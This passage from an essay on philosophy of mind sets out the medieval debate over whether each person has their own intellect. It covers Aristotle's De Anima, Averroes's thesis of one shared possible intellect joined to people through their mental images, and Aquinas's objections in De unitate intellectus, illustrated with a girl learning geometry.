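# Who Understands: The Whole Person, a Separate Intellect, or a Machine?

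## Aristotle's question about what in us understands

The dispute over the unity of the intellect concerns what does the understanding when a person understands what a triangle is. It might be the whole person, one part of the person, or something outside all human beings that they share. The dispute goes back to a few short, difficult passages in Aristotle's *On the Soul* (fourth century BC), and it reached its height at the University of Paris around 1270. Averroes (1126–1198), a judge and philosopher of Muslim Spain whose commentaries guided Latin readers through Aristotle, had concluded that all human beings share one intellect, which connects to each of them through their mental images. The Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas answered in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* that a knower must have its own power to understand. Later philosophers have asked much the same question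 about the parts of a mind, groups of people and, most recently, computer programs.

Suppose a girl learns geometry from triangles her teacher draws in sand. Each triangle has a particular size and slightly crooked sides. From them she comes to understand what any triangle is, which has no size or crooked sides and holds even of triangles nobody has drawn. Aristotle describes this difference by distinguishing a thing from what it is to be that thing, such as flesh from what it is to be flesh, or a straight line from straightness. He thinks we apprehend the two either with different powers or with one power in two different states.

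### Form, power and image

For Aristotle, matter is whatever can take on a structure, and form is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is and enables it to act as such things act. In a triangle drawn in sand, the sand is the matter and the three-sided arrangement is the form. The form of a living thing is its soul, which does much more than give it a shape. Aristotle writes that if the eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye without sight is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue. The soul is to an animal's whole body what sight is to the eye. Plants have souls too, since they feed and grow. The soul in this sense is not a ghost inside the body, and Aristotle thinks it is as pointless to ask whether soul and body are one thing as to ask whether wax and its shape are.

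Matter has the potential for a form, and the form makes that potential actual (medieval writers speak of potency and act). Actuality comes in two grades, which Aristotle illustrates with knowledge. Before her lesson, the girl can learn what a triangle is. After it, she knows what a triangle is, even while she is asleep, and this knowledge is actual in the first grade. When she uses it to work through a proof, it is actual in the second grade. A living thing has a soul whether or not it is awake, so Aristotle defines the soul as the first grade of actuality of a natural, organized body. A power is a capacity that a thing has and exercises in its acts, as an animal exercises sight in seeing.

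The lesson also leaves her with images. In Book III of *De Anima* (the Latin title of the same treatise), Aristotle explains imagination as a movement produced by the actual exercise of a sense. The resulting images stay in the sense organs after the object has gone. Medieval writers call such an image a phantasm, after his word *phantasia*. The girl's phantasm of the triangle is as particular as the figure in the sand, with a definite size and perhaps a smudge at one corner. It is also less than a judgement, since people can, as Aristotle observes, picture the sun as a foot across while convinced that it is larger than the inhabited earth.

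What she understands by means of the phantasm is different from the phantasm itself. When someone knows a stone, Aristotle argues, the stone itself cannot be in the soul, so its form must be. Medieval writers call a form in this condition, free of any particular size or material, an intelligible species ("species" here means roughly "form"). It is the universal content by which an intellect understands triangles. Aristotle writes that the soul never thinks without an image, or phantasm, and that it thinks the forms *in* the images. A mathematician considers the triangle apart from any material, much as someone might consider the hollowness of a snub nose without the flesh, though no hollowness exists by itself. But Aristotle also denies that concepts are images, even if they cannot occur without them (432a, in the standard page numbering for Aristotle).

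The remaining terms come from chapters four and five of Book III. Something must be able to receive universal ideas. This capacity is the possible intellect, which resembles a blank writing tablet before it receives any. Averroes calls it the material intellect because it receives forms as matter does, though it has no matter in it. A phantasm of one smudged triangle, however, is not yet universal, just as a colour in a dark room is not yet visible. Aristotle reasons that throughout nature there is something that can become all the things of a kind, and also a cause that makes them, as a craft works on its material. He concludes that the soul must also contain both, a mind that becomes all things and a mind that makes all things. He compares the second with light, which turns potential colours into actual ones. His chapter on this second mind, which later writers call the agent intellect,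 is barely two paragraphs long.

### The passages that pull apart

Aristotle seems to give more than one answer to the question of what in us understands. In Book I he warns against saying that the soul is angry, pities or thinks. Saying that the soul is angry is as inexact as saying that it weaves or builds houses, and it is better to say that the human being is angry, pities or thinks with the soul (408b). So the girl understands the triangle with her soul.

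A few lines later, however, Aristotle writes that mind seems to be an independent substance within the soul and to be indestructible. His evidence is old age. An old man with the right kind of eye would see as well as a young one, so his sight fails because of the organ, and thinking likewise declines because some other inward part decays. Yet he still attributes thinking, loving and hating to "that which has mind" rather than to mind itself, and says that memory and love stop when that composite perishes. Within one paragraph, then, he describes a perishable human being who thinks and an imperishable something by which the human being thinks, without explaining how the two are related.

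Book II has the strongest text for the view that the human being is what understands. Aristotle points out that people know by knowledge and by the soul, just as they are healthy by health and by the body. Knowledge and health are forms, and the soul and the body receive them. He then argues that the soul is itself a form, the form of a certain kind of body, because it is that by which, in the primary sense, we live, perceive and think (414a). He lists thinking with living and perceiving and makes no exception for it. If thinking belongs in that list, the girl understands by her own form, which is as much hers as her life is. Aquinas bases much of his case on this passage.

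Just before it, though, Aristotle writes that there is no evidence yet about mind, and that mind seems to be a widely different kind of soul, as different as the eternal is from the perishable (413b). The previous chapter also ends by leaving open whether the soul is the actuality of its body in the way a sailor is the actuality of a ship, which he moves but can also leave.

In Book III, Aristotle describes mind as unmixed with the body, impassible (nothing it thinks about can damage it) and separable from the body. He repeats all of this for the mind that makes all things, and adds that it alone is immortal and eternal and that without it nothing thinks. That hardly sounds like a description of something in one mortal girl. But he introduces the discussion as an inquiry into "the part of the soul with which the soul knows and thinks", and a separate being would not be part of the soul.

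Aristotle calls the intellect "separate", which can mean that it is separate from the soul's other powers, that it has no bodily organ, or that it exists as a substance on its own. Only the last sense puts the intellect outside the girl. Aquinas takes Aristotle to mean separate from the other powers in Book II and without an organ in Book III. Averroes takes him to mean a separate substance, a being that exists without matter and is no part of any body.

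Readers have also disagreed about whether the possible intellect and the agent intellect have the same standing. According to the review of Stephen Ogden's *Averroes on Intellect* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most commentators, ancient and modern, treat the two differently, positing one eternal agent intellect and many receiving intellects, which often come into being and perish. Averroes and Aquinas, though opponents, are both in the minority that treats them alike, Averroes as separate substances and Aquinas as powers of each person's soul. Aristotle's text allows all these readings. Frans de Haas (2019), in *Intellect in Alexander of Aphrodisias and John Philoponus*, remarks that Aristotle left his heirs a challenge rather than a lucid theory.

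### Why an intellect would need no organ

Aristotle argues that the intellect has no organ by comparing thinking with perceiving (429a). Each receives a form from its object, and whatever receives a form must not already have it. Aquinas illustrates the point with the pupil of the eye: if the pupil had a colour of its own, that colour would interfere with seeing the colours outside. Because sight perceives only colours, the pupil needs to lack only colour and can still be wet or cold. The intellect can think about every kind of body, so it must lack the nature of every kind of body. Aristotle concludes that it has no nature except its capacity and is nothing actual before it thinks. It therefore cannot work through an organ, because any organ is a body, warm or cold, and the intellect would have that character before it began to think.

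The argument is weakest in moving from the eye to the intellect. A tint in the pupil obstructs sight because color is what sight detects and the tint lies in the path of the light. It is much less clear that warm tissue would obstruct the thought of warmth. The girl does not become three-sided when she understands triangles, so an organ with its own shape would not obviously stop her from thinking of other shapes. Aristotle could reply with his doctrine that actual knowledge is identical with its object and that the mind in some way becomes what it thinks. But then the argument depends on that doctrine, which someone who takes knowledge to be a relation between brain states and things in the world has little reason to accept.

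Aristotle also argues from observation. A very loud noise leaves people unable to hear well for a while, and a brilliant colour does the same to sight, but thinking about something highly intelligible leaves a person better able to think about lesser things. The obvious objection is that hard thinking tires people out. Aristotle can attribute the fatigue to the body, as he does with drunkenness and old age, because thought needs images and images depend on the senses. This reply protects his conclusion, but it makes the observation nearly worthless as evidence, since no amount of mental exhaustion could count against him.

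Even if one of these arguments works, it shows only that the intellect has no organ, and a power without an organ might still be one of the girl's powers. Aquinas insists on this when he distinguishes between the soul being the act of a body and a part of the soul being the act of a body.

### Alexander, Themistius and Avicenna

Alexander of Aphrodisias, who taught around AD 200, tied the intellect most closely to the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias*, he took the soul to be the perishable form of the body and the receiving intellect to be an aptitude of that soul. Aristotle had compared this intellect to a blank writing tablet, but on Alexander's view it is more like the tablet's blankness than the tablet itself. He identified the agent intellect with God, which ruled out personal immortality.

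Themistius, a philosopher and senator in fourth-century Constantinople, placed more of the intellect within the individual. In *Themistius*, de Haas (2018) interprets him as saying that each person has a potential intellect from birth and later also a productive one, that the two together make up "the I", and that a single divine intellect illuminates all the productive ones as the sun illuminates many eyes. Themistius wanted a single source because he thought people could not understand one another, and no pupil could learn what a teacher knows, unless they shared an intellect.

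Avicenna (980–1037), the Persian physician and philosopher, held that each person has an immaterial intellect, while the agent intellect is a single being outside us that serves all of humankind. A connection with one particular body distinguishes each person's intellect from the rest. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he must carefully reconcile this with his view that matter is what makes it possible to have many individuals of one kind.

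Alexander's version is open to the objection that the tablet itself, rather than its blankness, receives writing. Still, he agrees with Themistius and Avicenna that each person has their own receiving intellect. They disagree about what that intellect is and how much of the agent intellect's work happens inside the person.

### Three questions to keep apart

These positions are hard to compare as long as "where is the understanding?" passes for a single question. It covers at least three.

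One question is where a representation is located. Here, a representation is a state of something that carries information about something else, and it can exist where nobody understands anything. The figure in the sand is a representation, and so is the girl's phantasm, which Averroes and Aquinas both place in her. They disagree about where the intelligible species, the universal content, is located. Aquinas places it in her own intellect, and Averroes places it in the intellect that everyone shares.

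What has the power to understand is a separate question. The sand carries a triangle but lacks this power, while the sleeping girl has it even though she is not using it. In a passage about the senses (426b), Aristotle says that a single thing must be aware of both white and sweet to tell them apart. If one person tastes the sweetness and another sees the white, neither has yet noticed the difference. He applies this condition to thinking as well as perceiving. Two separate agents who each have half of a comparison do not make that comparison merely by both existing.

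That leaves the question of whose act the understanding is. This is separate from the question about power, even though the thing that has a power is ordinarily the thing that acts. Aristotle's account of hearing shows why. When a bell rings and someone hears it, the sounding and the hearing are one event, which takes place in the hearer (426a). The bell supplies what is heard but does not hear. De Haas traces the same principle in Themistius's treatment of teaching, where the teacher's activity and the pupil's are also one. So a thing can supply the content of an act, or start it, while the act belongs to something else.

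The girl's phantasms certainly supply content for her understanding. Whether the act of understanding is hers depends partly on how we read Aristotle's remark that human beings think *with* the soul. If people think with the intellect as they see with their eyes, she can understand only if the power is her own. If they think with it as they might cut with a borrowed saw, the understanding could be hers even if the power lies in something outside her.

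## Averroes: one intellect joined to each person through images

The unicity thesis is Averroes's claim that all human beings share one eternal possible intellect, the capacity to receive universal ideas. Each person still has their own soul, with its own senses, imagination and memory.

### From a personal intellect to a shared one

Averroes wrote three commentaries on *On the Soul*: a short summary, a mid-length paraphrase, and the *Long Commentary on Aristotle's De Anima*, which includes all of Aristotle's text and discusses it passage by passage. Only the *Long Commentary* contains the unicity thesis. The thesis is in comment 5 on Book III, which discusses at great length the few lines (429a21–24) where Aristotle says that the intellect has no nature except its capacity.

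Coda (2023), in *Studia graeco-arabica*, notes that the Arabic of the Long Commentary is lost except for fragments, so scholars rely on Michael Scot's Latin translation. This reliance can affect how they interpret Averroes's philosophy. In the Latin, the intellect extracts a universal from an image. But Brenet (2005), in *Averroès a-t-il inventé une théorie des deux sujets de la pensée?*, reports Sirat and Geoffroy's suggestion that Averroes may have written something closer to "the universal appears" when the intellect inspects the image. The Latin describes an operation on the image, while the suggested wording might describe only what comes into view.

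Taylor's *Themistius and the Development of Averroes' Noetics* (2012) shows that in the two earlier commentaries, every human being has their own possible intellect. In the Short Commentary, this intellect is a disposition of the forms in a person's imagination to receive universal ideas. By the Middle Commentary, Averroes thought this tied the intellect too closely to the body, so he described it as belonging to a person without mixing with the body, much as a heavenly soul moves its sphere without combining with it as form combines with matter. He also called the idea of a separate substance whose existence consists in a readiness to receive absurd, because potentiality belongs to material things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Rushd* (his Arabic name) adds that he once called the idea of a shared intellect "repulsive".

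In the Long Commentary, Averroes drops the objection. He now says that the possible intellect is a "fourth kind of being", distinct from matter, from form and from the composite of the two, so it can have potentiality without being material. He knew this was a strange claim. He wrote that he had reached it "after long reflection and intense care" and had not seen it in anyone before him.

Scholars disagree about what changed his mind. Taylor thinks that when Averroes reread Themistius closely for the Long Commentary, he took from Themistius's argument about mutual understanding the principle that an idea such as *horse* must be the same single idea in everybody who has it. Ogden (2022), in *Averroes on Intellect*, holds that no earlier commentator can account for the change and that only new arguments could have persuaded Averroes. Coda, reviewing the book, points to thirty-five explicit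 quotations from Themistius in the Long Commentary. These show that Averroes was reading Themistius, but he had earlier taken Themistius to give each person a separate receiving intellect, so he still needed some reason of his own to conclude that everyone shares one.

One such reason, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, was a conflict among three claims that each look plausible:

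- Human beings think abstractly.
- Nothing bodily can think abstractly.
- Human beings are bodily.

Averroes came to believe that every attempt to fit an immaterial power inside a human being, including his own, had failed. He therefore gave "human being" two meanings. In the first, a human being is a body together with its own form, so the girl is wholly bodily and does not think abstractly. The second also includes the intellects that work with her images, so she thinks abstractly but is not wholly bodily. The encyclopedia calls this the first developed statement of the extended-mind thesis, the view that a being's cognitive system can extend beyond its organism.

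### What the brain does

Averroes assigned more of cognition to the brain than most premodern philosophers did. When the girl looks at the figure in the sand, a power called the common sense gathers what her separate senses perceive, and imagination forms the phantasm from it.

The next power is the cogitative power, which Averroes places in the middle of the brain, between imagination at the front and memory at the back. Taylor (1999), in *Averroes' Epistemology and its Critique by Aquinas*, describes it as separating what an individual thing is from the sensible features that come with it. In the girl's case, it would set aside the colour of the sand and the smudge at one corner and pick out this three-sided figure, which she then stores in memory. Averroes compares the whole process to removing rind until only the fruit is left. He holds that other animals have imagination but no cogitative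 power, so they grasp only how things look.

However many details the girl strips from her image, it is still an image of one particular triangle. Her cogitative power belongs to a particular body, and Averroes does not think any such power can form an idea that applies to an unlimited number of triangles. She needs the agent intellect to get from the image of this triangle to the concept of a triangle.

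Averroes explains the agent intellect's role by correcting Aristotle's comparison with craft, in a passage translated by Taylor (2008) in *Averroes*. A craftsman imposes on his material a form that was not there in any way beforehand. If the agent intellect worked like that, it could put ideas straight into the possible intellect, and nobody would need senses or imagination to learn. But images alone are not enough either, since then there would be no difference between a universal and an individual. So the images supply the content, and the agent intellect makes that content universal. Avicenna, by contrast, thought that intelligible forms flow into human souls from the agent intellect.

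For Averroes, this is abstraction, and understanding is receiving the content once the agent intellect has made it intelligible. The possible intellect does the receiving. So far, it could be inside the girl, and her teacher could have a different one. Averroes gives one argument that it is outside her and another that she and her teacher use the same one.

### The argument from how an intellect receives ideas

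Ogden calls the first argument the Determinate Particular Argument. A determinate particular is a "this", an individual that one could point to. Following the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, with its assumptions written out, it runs:

1. People understand universal ideas.
2. To understand a universal idea, an intellect must receive it as universal, which is to say as actually intelligible.
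3. A body, or a power in a body, is a determinate particular, and whatever it receives becomes particular in it.
4. An idea that has become particular is only potentially intelligible, as a phantasm is.
5. So if the possible intellect were a body or a power in a body, nobody would understand universal ideas.
6. Therefore the possible intellect is neither of these. It exists apart from matter, and what exists apart from matter is eternal.

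In an early statement of the argument, Thomas Aquinas gives the general rule behind step 3, that a thing receives whatever it receives in its own manner. He credits this rule to Dionysius and the *Book of Causes*. He also explains the problem in step 4. If the girl's idea of a triangle were itself particular, she would need a second idea to understand it, and then a third to understand the second.

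Step 3 is easy to doubt. The word "triangle" on a page is a particular patch of ink, yet it stands for all triangles, so a particular thing can apparently have general content. Averroes could answer that the ink is general only for a reader who already understands the word, and that the argument is about the reader. That is a fair reply about ink, but it does not rule out a bodily state that is particular in its existence and general in what it represents, with no need for a second reader inside the head to interpret it. To rule that out, Averroes needs the rule about reception to apply to what an idea is about as well as to how it exists, and it is not obvious that it does.

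The shared intellect is itself one individual thing, so Ogden concludes only that the possible intellect cannot be a *material* particular. It is still a particular, and Coda quotes his description of it as "a higher order of immaterial determinate particular". But if matter, not individuality, prevents an idea from being received as universal, it is hard to see why each person could not have their own immaterial intellect that receives *triangle* as universal.

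Ogden's main point about the first argument is that, even if all its premises are granted, it proves that the possible intellect is separate from matter, and perhaps eternal, but not how many such intellects there are. Most scholars have thought that it also proves there is only one, because they read Averroes as holding that a kind needs matter to have more than one member. Ogden replies that this was a common medieval view but not quite Averroes's. Averroes accepts many separate intellects, which share a species and differ "analogically".

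An Averroist could reply that the separate intellects form a hierarchy with the human ones at the bottom, so their order might be enough to tell them apart. Two pupils' intellects would have no such order between them, so it is unclear what would make them two except the pupils' bodies, which Averroes wants to exclude. But this reply is an additional argument, with premises about the heavens that the six steps above do not contain.

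Ogden leaves undecided whether Averroes *believed* that his first argument proved oneness. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the text is clearer, because before giving the second argument, Averroes appeals to the first to reject a plurality of possible intellects and says that the intellect is one for all human beings. But Ogden observes that Averroes declares "those questions" dissolved only after the second argument, which suggests that the number of intellects was still in doubt until then. The reviewer answers that "those questions" may be the puzzles that oneness creates, such as why one person's learning does not make everybody learn.

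The Latin sentence, which Brenet prints, gives the reviewer some support. In it, Averroes says that the questions are resolved once we take the idea in you and me to be many in one respect and one in another. That is a solution to the puzzles about oneness. This support is not conclusive, since the lines just before the sentence also argue against a plurality. The reviewer seems to explain better what Averroes thought he had shown, while Ogden is right about what the premises support.

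### The argument from two people with one idea

If Ogden is right, the weight of the unicity thesis falls on an argument that takes up only a few lines near the end of comment 5. Readers have often treated it as an afterthought. Ogden calls it the Unity Argument and considers it the decisive one. With the girl and her teacher as the two people, it runs:

1. Suppose that the teacher and the girl each have their own possible intellect, and that both understand what a triangle is.
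2. Then there are two ideas of the triangle, one in each intellect. They are one in kind and two in number.
3. For these to be the same idea, there must be some further idea that unites them.
4. Ideas do not float free, so this further idea must exist in some intellect.
5. If it exists in another individual intellect, there are now three ideas in three intellects, and something must unite all three.
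6. The same step repeats without end, so nothing ever makes the teacher's idea and the girl's the same.
7. But they do have the same idea, or she could not learn from him. Therefore they do not have separate possible intellects.

Averroes considers the reply that the teacher's knowledge might produce knowledge in the girl as one fire lights another, giving her a new idea similar in kind to his. He calls this impossible but gives no reason in the passage. It is the most natural reply for a modern reader, who would probably say that teaching puts a pupil's mind in a state similar to the teacher's. Averroes would presumably answer that "similar in kind" only restates the problem, since he has just argued that two ideas of one kind need something to unite them.

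So the argument depends almost entirely on step 3. Two triangles in the sand are both triangles without needing a third triangle to make them so. Why should two ideas need a third idea? The best case for Averroes is that an intellect abstracts something common from individuals of one kind. If the teacher's idea and the girl's idea are two such individuals, neither is yet the common thing, and both are more like the triangles in the sand than like what those triangles have in common.

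Ogden reviews the ancient and medieval replies and finds a satisfactory one in Avicenna and Aquinas. On their account, the teacher's idea and the girl's are the same because both are ideas of one essence, what it is to be a triangle, and no third idea is needed to make them so. Ogden adds that this reply would probably not have satisfied Averroes, because the teacher and the girl still do not literally share one idea.

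The Unity Argument works, then, if shared knowledge requires people to have numerically the same idea. Averroes's evidence is that pupils learn from teachers, but this doesn't seem to require a single shared idea. When the girl says that a triangle has three sides and the teacher agrees, they must be talking about the same thing, but they could do so with two ideas if both are about triangles. Ogden is still right that the argument deserves more attention than it usually gets. Anyone who holds that people have separate ideas must explain what makes two of them ideas of the same thing, and saying that they are alike only begins to explain this.

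### One idea with two subjects

Averroes saw the most obvious objection and called it formidable. If everyone shares one possible intellect, everyone should also share its acts of understanding. When the girl learns what a triangle is, a fisherman who has never heard of geometry should know it at the same moment, but he does not.

A related difficulty is explaining how a person can start to understand something at a particular time. The agent intellect and the possible intellect are both eternal, and if an eternal cause has always been acting on an eternal recipient, the result should always have existed. Averroes reports that Themistius and others accepted that the result is eternal. He objects that they could then no longer speak of a maker and a product, because making something implies a time before it existed.

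He answers both difficulties by saying that an idea has two subjects, meaning two things it depends on in different ways. The *subject of truth* gives the idea its content, such as making it an idea of triangles rather than horses. The *subject of existence* is what the idea exists in. For a universal idea, the subject of truth is the phantasm in a person's imagination, and the subject of existence is the shared possible intellect.

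Averroes justifies this by comparing understanding with sensation. When a man sees a green leaf, his seeing depends on the leaf, which makes it a true perception of green, and on his power of sight, in which the perceived form comes to exist. Averroes says that understanding differs here only in that the subject of truth, the thing that makes the act true, is inside the soul rather than outside it.

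Aristotle compares thinking to sensing, but Brenet points out that he nowhere says that sensation has two subjects. Averroes therefore added the part of the comparison that his argument depends on. The phrase "two subjects" later became famous, but Brenet finds it stated explicitly only twice in the Long Commentary, both times in comment 5. Averroes uses it once to explain how thoughts can begin and end and once to explain how an idea can be both one and many.

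According to Brenet, Averroes holds that the universal idea gets its content from the phantasm but does not exist in it, just as a man's seeing does not exist in the leaf he sees. Brenet says Averroes's Latin opponents misunderstood this because they took the two subjects to be two containers, so that the idea would exist in the shared intellect and a second time in the person.

Distinguishing the two subjects answers the objections. The fisherman has no phantasm from which the agent intellect could draw the idea of a triangle, so he does not learn geometry on Tuesday. Although both intellects are eternal, the girl's understanding has a beginning because her phantasm has one. Averroes says that actual ideas come to be and perish only with respect to the subject that makes them true.

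Averroes uses the same distinction to explain how the shared intellect is both outside people and joined to them. It is outside them as the one thing in which ideas exist, but it is joined to everyone who supplies the images, or phantasms, from which those ideas come. He calls this joining conjunction. The girl is joined to the intellect with respect to triangles, and only through her images, so conjunction is not a permanent bond between the intellect and a body.

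### Two pupils and one triangle

Suppose a boy sits beside the girl at the lesson. They see the same figures from slightly different angles, and each forms their own phantasm. Hers is large and has the smudge, while his is small and tilts to the left. At this stage, each child's own cogitative power separates *this three-sided figure* from the colour and the tilt and passes it to that child's own memory.

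The agent intellect makes the content of each child's phantasm actually intelligible, and the possible intellect receives it. It receives the same content through both phantasms, because the differences between them belonged to the sand, the angle and the children. So there is one idea of the triangle. Its subject of existence is the possible intellect, and its two subjects of truth are the children's phantasms. The children think of the same thing, as the Unity Argument requires, but their acts of thinking it are distinct because their phantasms are.

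On the way home the girl thinks about triangles and the boy thinks about lunch. Averroes explains this difference by the will. In a passage that Taylor translates, he follows Aristotle in observing that people can think, but not sense, whenever they wish. The girl can see a triangle only if one is in front of her, but to think about triangles she needs only the images she already has. When she calls up an image, the shared intellect abstracts and understands what is in it. Averroes therefore traces both acts to our will, even though the powers that carry them out are eternal substances.

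If she needed the idea of a triangle to decide to think about triangles, her decision would already be an act of the shared intellect. Averroes can avoid this if she chooses an image instead. She wishes to dwell on the figure in the sand, and the universal idea follows. This works well for triangles but less well for a figure with a thousand sides, which she can reason about but cannot picture distinctly from one with nine hundred and ninety-nine. If the two blurred images are alike, something other than the image must determine which figure she is thinking of. Averroes might say that she builds the thought from clear images of sides and of counting. But then she combines universal ideas to reach the new one, and it is no longer clear that an image gives that idea its content.

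Years later, the boy has forgotten what a triangle is. According to Taylor, Averroes mentions in the Middle Commentary an explanation of forgetting that he attributes to Themistius and most other commentators, that ideas perish when the images that go with them pass away. The Long Commentary allows him to be more exact. The phantasms in the boy's brain have decayed, so he no longer supplies the idea with a subject of truth, and his conjunction with the intellect with respect to triangles has ended. The idea itself still exists in the possible intellect, and the girl still thinks it. If the boy takes the lesson again, he will form new images but return to the same idea.

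This account of forgetting may be too simple. The boy might remember the drawings and still be unable to say what a triangle is. He would have the image without the understanding, like a younger brother who watched the whole lesson and learned nothing. So an image cannot be enough for conjunction. Averroes could reply that both boys lack the refined content, supplied by the cogitative power, that picks out the figure's three-sidedness, and that a remembered picture does not include it. This reply seems right, but it makes much of the difference between understanding and not understanding depend on a power of the brain.

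If the girl forgets too, the idea's survival depends on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the possible intellect needs human images to operate and even to exist. Averroes thinks it is eternal only because the human species is. Somebody is probably always supplying an image for an idea as common as *triangle*, but this is less likely for a theorem that one person proves and never tells anyone. When that person dies, the theorem loses its only subject of truth, and the eternity of the species does not by itself provide another.

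Averroes can call the girl's thoughts hers because she decides, by her will, when the shared intellect thinks of triangles through her images. Those images also partly determine which thought it is. But his comparison with sensation counts against calling the thoughts hers. When a man sees a leaf, he is on the side of the subject of existence, because the seeing takes place in him. The leaf, which sees nothing, is on the side of the subject of truth. The girl's phantasm corresponds to the leaf, so Aquinas objects that she is not the one who understands.

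## Aquinas: a knower must have the power to understand

In the first two chapters of *De unitate intellectus* (1270), Aquinas interprets Aristotle and his Greek and Arabic readers. In the third, he asks whether a separate intellect could explain how anybody understands anything. He starts with the act of understanding because he agrees with Aristotle that we learn what a power is from what it does. His argument in this chapter depends on the sentence *hic homo intelligit*, "this man understands", where "this man" means any individual human being, such as the girl in the geometry lesson.

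Aquinas considers the sentence obvious. Nobody would ask what an intellect is without already understanding something, and people who ask want to know about the thing by which they themselves understand. If Averroes's theory implies that the girl does not understand, he thinks it fails to explain the fact that made people want a theory.

### From the act to the form

With its steps numbered, the argument at the start of the chapter runs:

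1. This individual human being understands.
2. What this individual first understands by is the intellect.
3. A thing acts only so far as it is actual, and its form is what makes it actual.
4. So what a thing first acts by is its form.
5. So the intellect is this individual's form, or a power of that form.
6. A separate substance is neither the form of a human body nor a power of such a form.
7. Therefore the intellect by which this individual understands is not a separate substance.

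"First" here means "in the primary sense". People know by knowledge and also by the soul, but by the soul only because it has knowledge, so knowledge is what they first know by. Knowledge is a form that the girl gains at the lesson and could lose again, whereas her soul is the form that makes her a human being. Step 4 covers both kinds of form, so it requires the intellect to be in her, as knowledge is in someone who knows or heat is in something hot, but not to be her soul.

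Step 5 allows for a power because Aquinas agrees with Averroes that the intellect has no organ. He needs the girl's soul to be the form of her body even though one of the soul's powers belongs to no part of her body. He compares the soul to a magnet, whose form gives it a power to attract iron that none of its elements has. He argues that the nobler a form is, the further its powers go beyond matter, and that the human soul's powers go furthest. But the magnet shows only that a body can have a power its elements lack, and attracting iron is still a bodily power. To support a power that uses no body at all, Aquinas has to rely on Aristotle's arguments that thinking has no organ.

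Averroes would object here that whatever the form of a body receives becomes particular, so such a form could never receive a universal idea. Aquinas answers that most forms exist only as long as the thing they belong to, while the human soul has an existence of its own, which it shares with the body. A form like that can have a power that matter does not limit. Much of the dispute depends on whether such a form can exist, and the seven steps do not settle it.

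They do shift the burden of proof. If the intellect is not in the girl as a form or a power, defenders of a separate intellect must explain how its act can still be *her* act. Averroes appeals to conjunction through phantasms, and Aquinas raises three objections to this account.

### Infants and mirrors

If phantasms join the girl to the intellect, they cannot do so until she has sensed something and kept an image of it. Aquinas objects that human beings have an intellect from the moment they come into existence. He credits this view to Aristotle's successor Theophrastus. He had not seen Theophrastus's books and quotes him from Themistius. In the earlier *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas gives the example of a child in the womb, who is already human and therefore rational, but has no images that an intellect could use.

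Aquinas reports two answers from Averroes. The first is that the child is human because of its cogitative power, which it has from the start. The second is that the child potentially understands, because its images are potentially intelligible and the shared intellect can join it. Aquinas replies that nothing is white until whiteness is in it, and likewise nobody has the power to understand merely because such a power might join them later. He compares the child to a light body, which in his physics naturally rises unless something holds it down. On Averroes's account, the child is more like a heavy body that might later become light.

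This objection assumes that the power to understand is what makes someone human. Averroes can reject that assumption, since he gives "human being" two meanings and a newborn fits one of them. But this reply conflicts somewhat with his description of the possible intellect as the first perfection of human beings, which Brenet notes in *A minha ideia* ("My Idea"), because a first perfection ought to be present before any act. Even if Aquinas is right, he has shown only that Averroes is wrong about infants. It is still open whether the girl, who has plenty of images, understands.

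Aquinas then uses Averroes's account of abstraction against him. In the girl's phantasm, the triangle is only potentially understood. It becomes actually understood once the agent intellect has abstracted it, and by then it is in the possible intellect. Since the idea is in a different condition in her phantasms than in the intellect, Aquinas concludes that ideas would separate the two instead of joining them.

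In *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas traces Averroes's mistake to an ambiguity. Light makes the colour of a wall "actually visible" in the sense that the colour can now act on an eye, even if the room is empty. The colour is actually seen only when somebody looks. In the same way, the agent intellect might make the girl's phantasm ready to act on an intellect while nothing in the girl is actually understood. Aquinas first discussed the subject at length in *Whether there is one soul or intellect for all human beings*, an article in his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*. There he also argues that the colour in the wall and the colour in the eye are not numerically the same, and infers that the content in the imagination and the content in the intellect are not the same either. There would then be two things with one subject each, rather than one thing with two subjects, as Averroes had claimed.

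Aquinas allows that a looser kind of union might remain, like that between a mirror and a man whose face appears in it. But a mirror represents, and nobody would say that the man does so because he is standing in front of it. *Blind Man, Mirror, and Fire*, an article on Aquinas's criticism of Avicenna and Averroes, observes that we do in a way call the image "his", and answers that we should distinguish what the image is about, the man, from what has the image, the mirror.

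Some modern readers have thought the objection from abstraction decisive. Taylor reports that Bernardo Carlos Bazán, writing in 1981, judged that it refuted Averroes on his own terms. The argument is that thinking requires actually intelligible forms, people have these forms only potentially, and so people take no part in the thinking. Yet Bazán also held that many of Aquinas's other criticisms fail, because Aquinas treats what Averroes calls the thing understood as if it were what Aquinas himself calls an intelligible species. For Aquinas, a species is a means by which one person's intellect understands, and each person who understands triangles has a different one. The thing understood, on Taylor's account of Averroes, is a single item in the shared intellect, to which everyone's word "triangle" refers.

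Averroes claimed that the phantasm gives the idea its content. If Brenet is right that his two subjects are not two containers, he also never claimed that the actual idea exists in the phantasm. *Averroes and Aquinas on the Agent Intellect's Causation of Intelligibles* interprets abstraction, in both philosophers, as a process in which an image, through the agent intellect's power, causes its intelligible likeness in an intellect that receives it. On this interpretation, abstraction connects the intellect to the phantasm as heating connects a pan to the fire, so the objection fails to show that there is no connection. The mirror is harder for Averroes to dismiss, because it shows that a causal connection can be real without making the effect the cause's own act. The man causes his reflection and determines what it looks like, but the mirror still does the representing.

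### The wall

In his last objection, Aquinas grants for the sake of argument that one and the same species is in both the girl's phantasms and the possible intellect. He argues that this would still not make her someone who understands.

His reason rests on a distinction between the likeness through which a thing is known and the power by which a knower knows it. When an animal looks at a white wall, it sees the wall through a species, which is the likeness of the wall's whiteness in the animal's sight, but it sees by its power of sight. Likewise, a person understands a triangle through an intelligible species, but by an intellective power. Contributing the species makes a thing an object of sight or thought, but only a thing that has the power sees or thinks.

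On Averroes's account, the content of the species comes from the girl and the power belongs to the shared intellect:

| | Seeing a wall | Understanding a triangle, according to Averroes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content comes from | The wall's colour | The girl's phantasm |
| What that source belongs to | The wall | The girl |
| What receives the content | The animal's sight | The shared possible intellect |
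| What sees or understands | The animal | The shared intellect |

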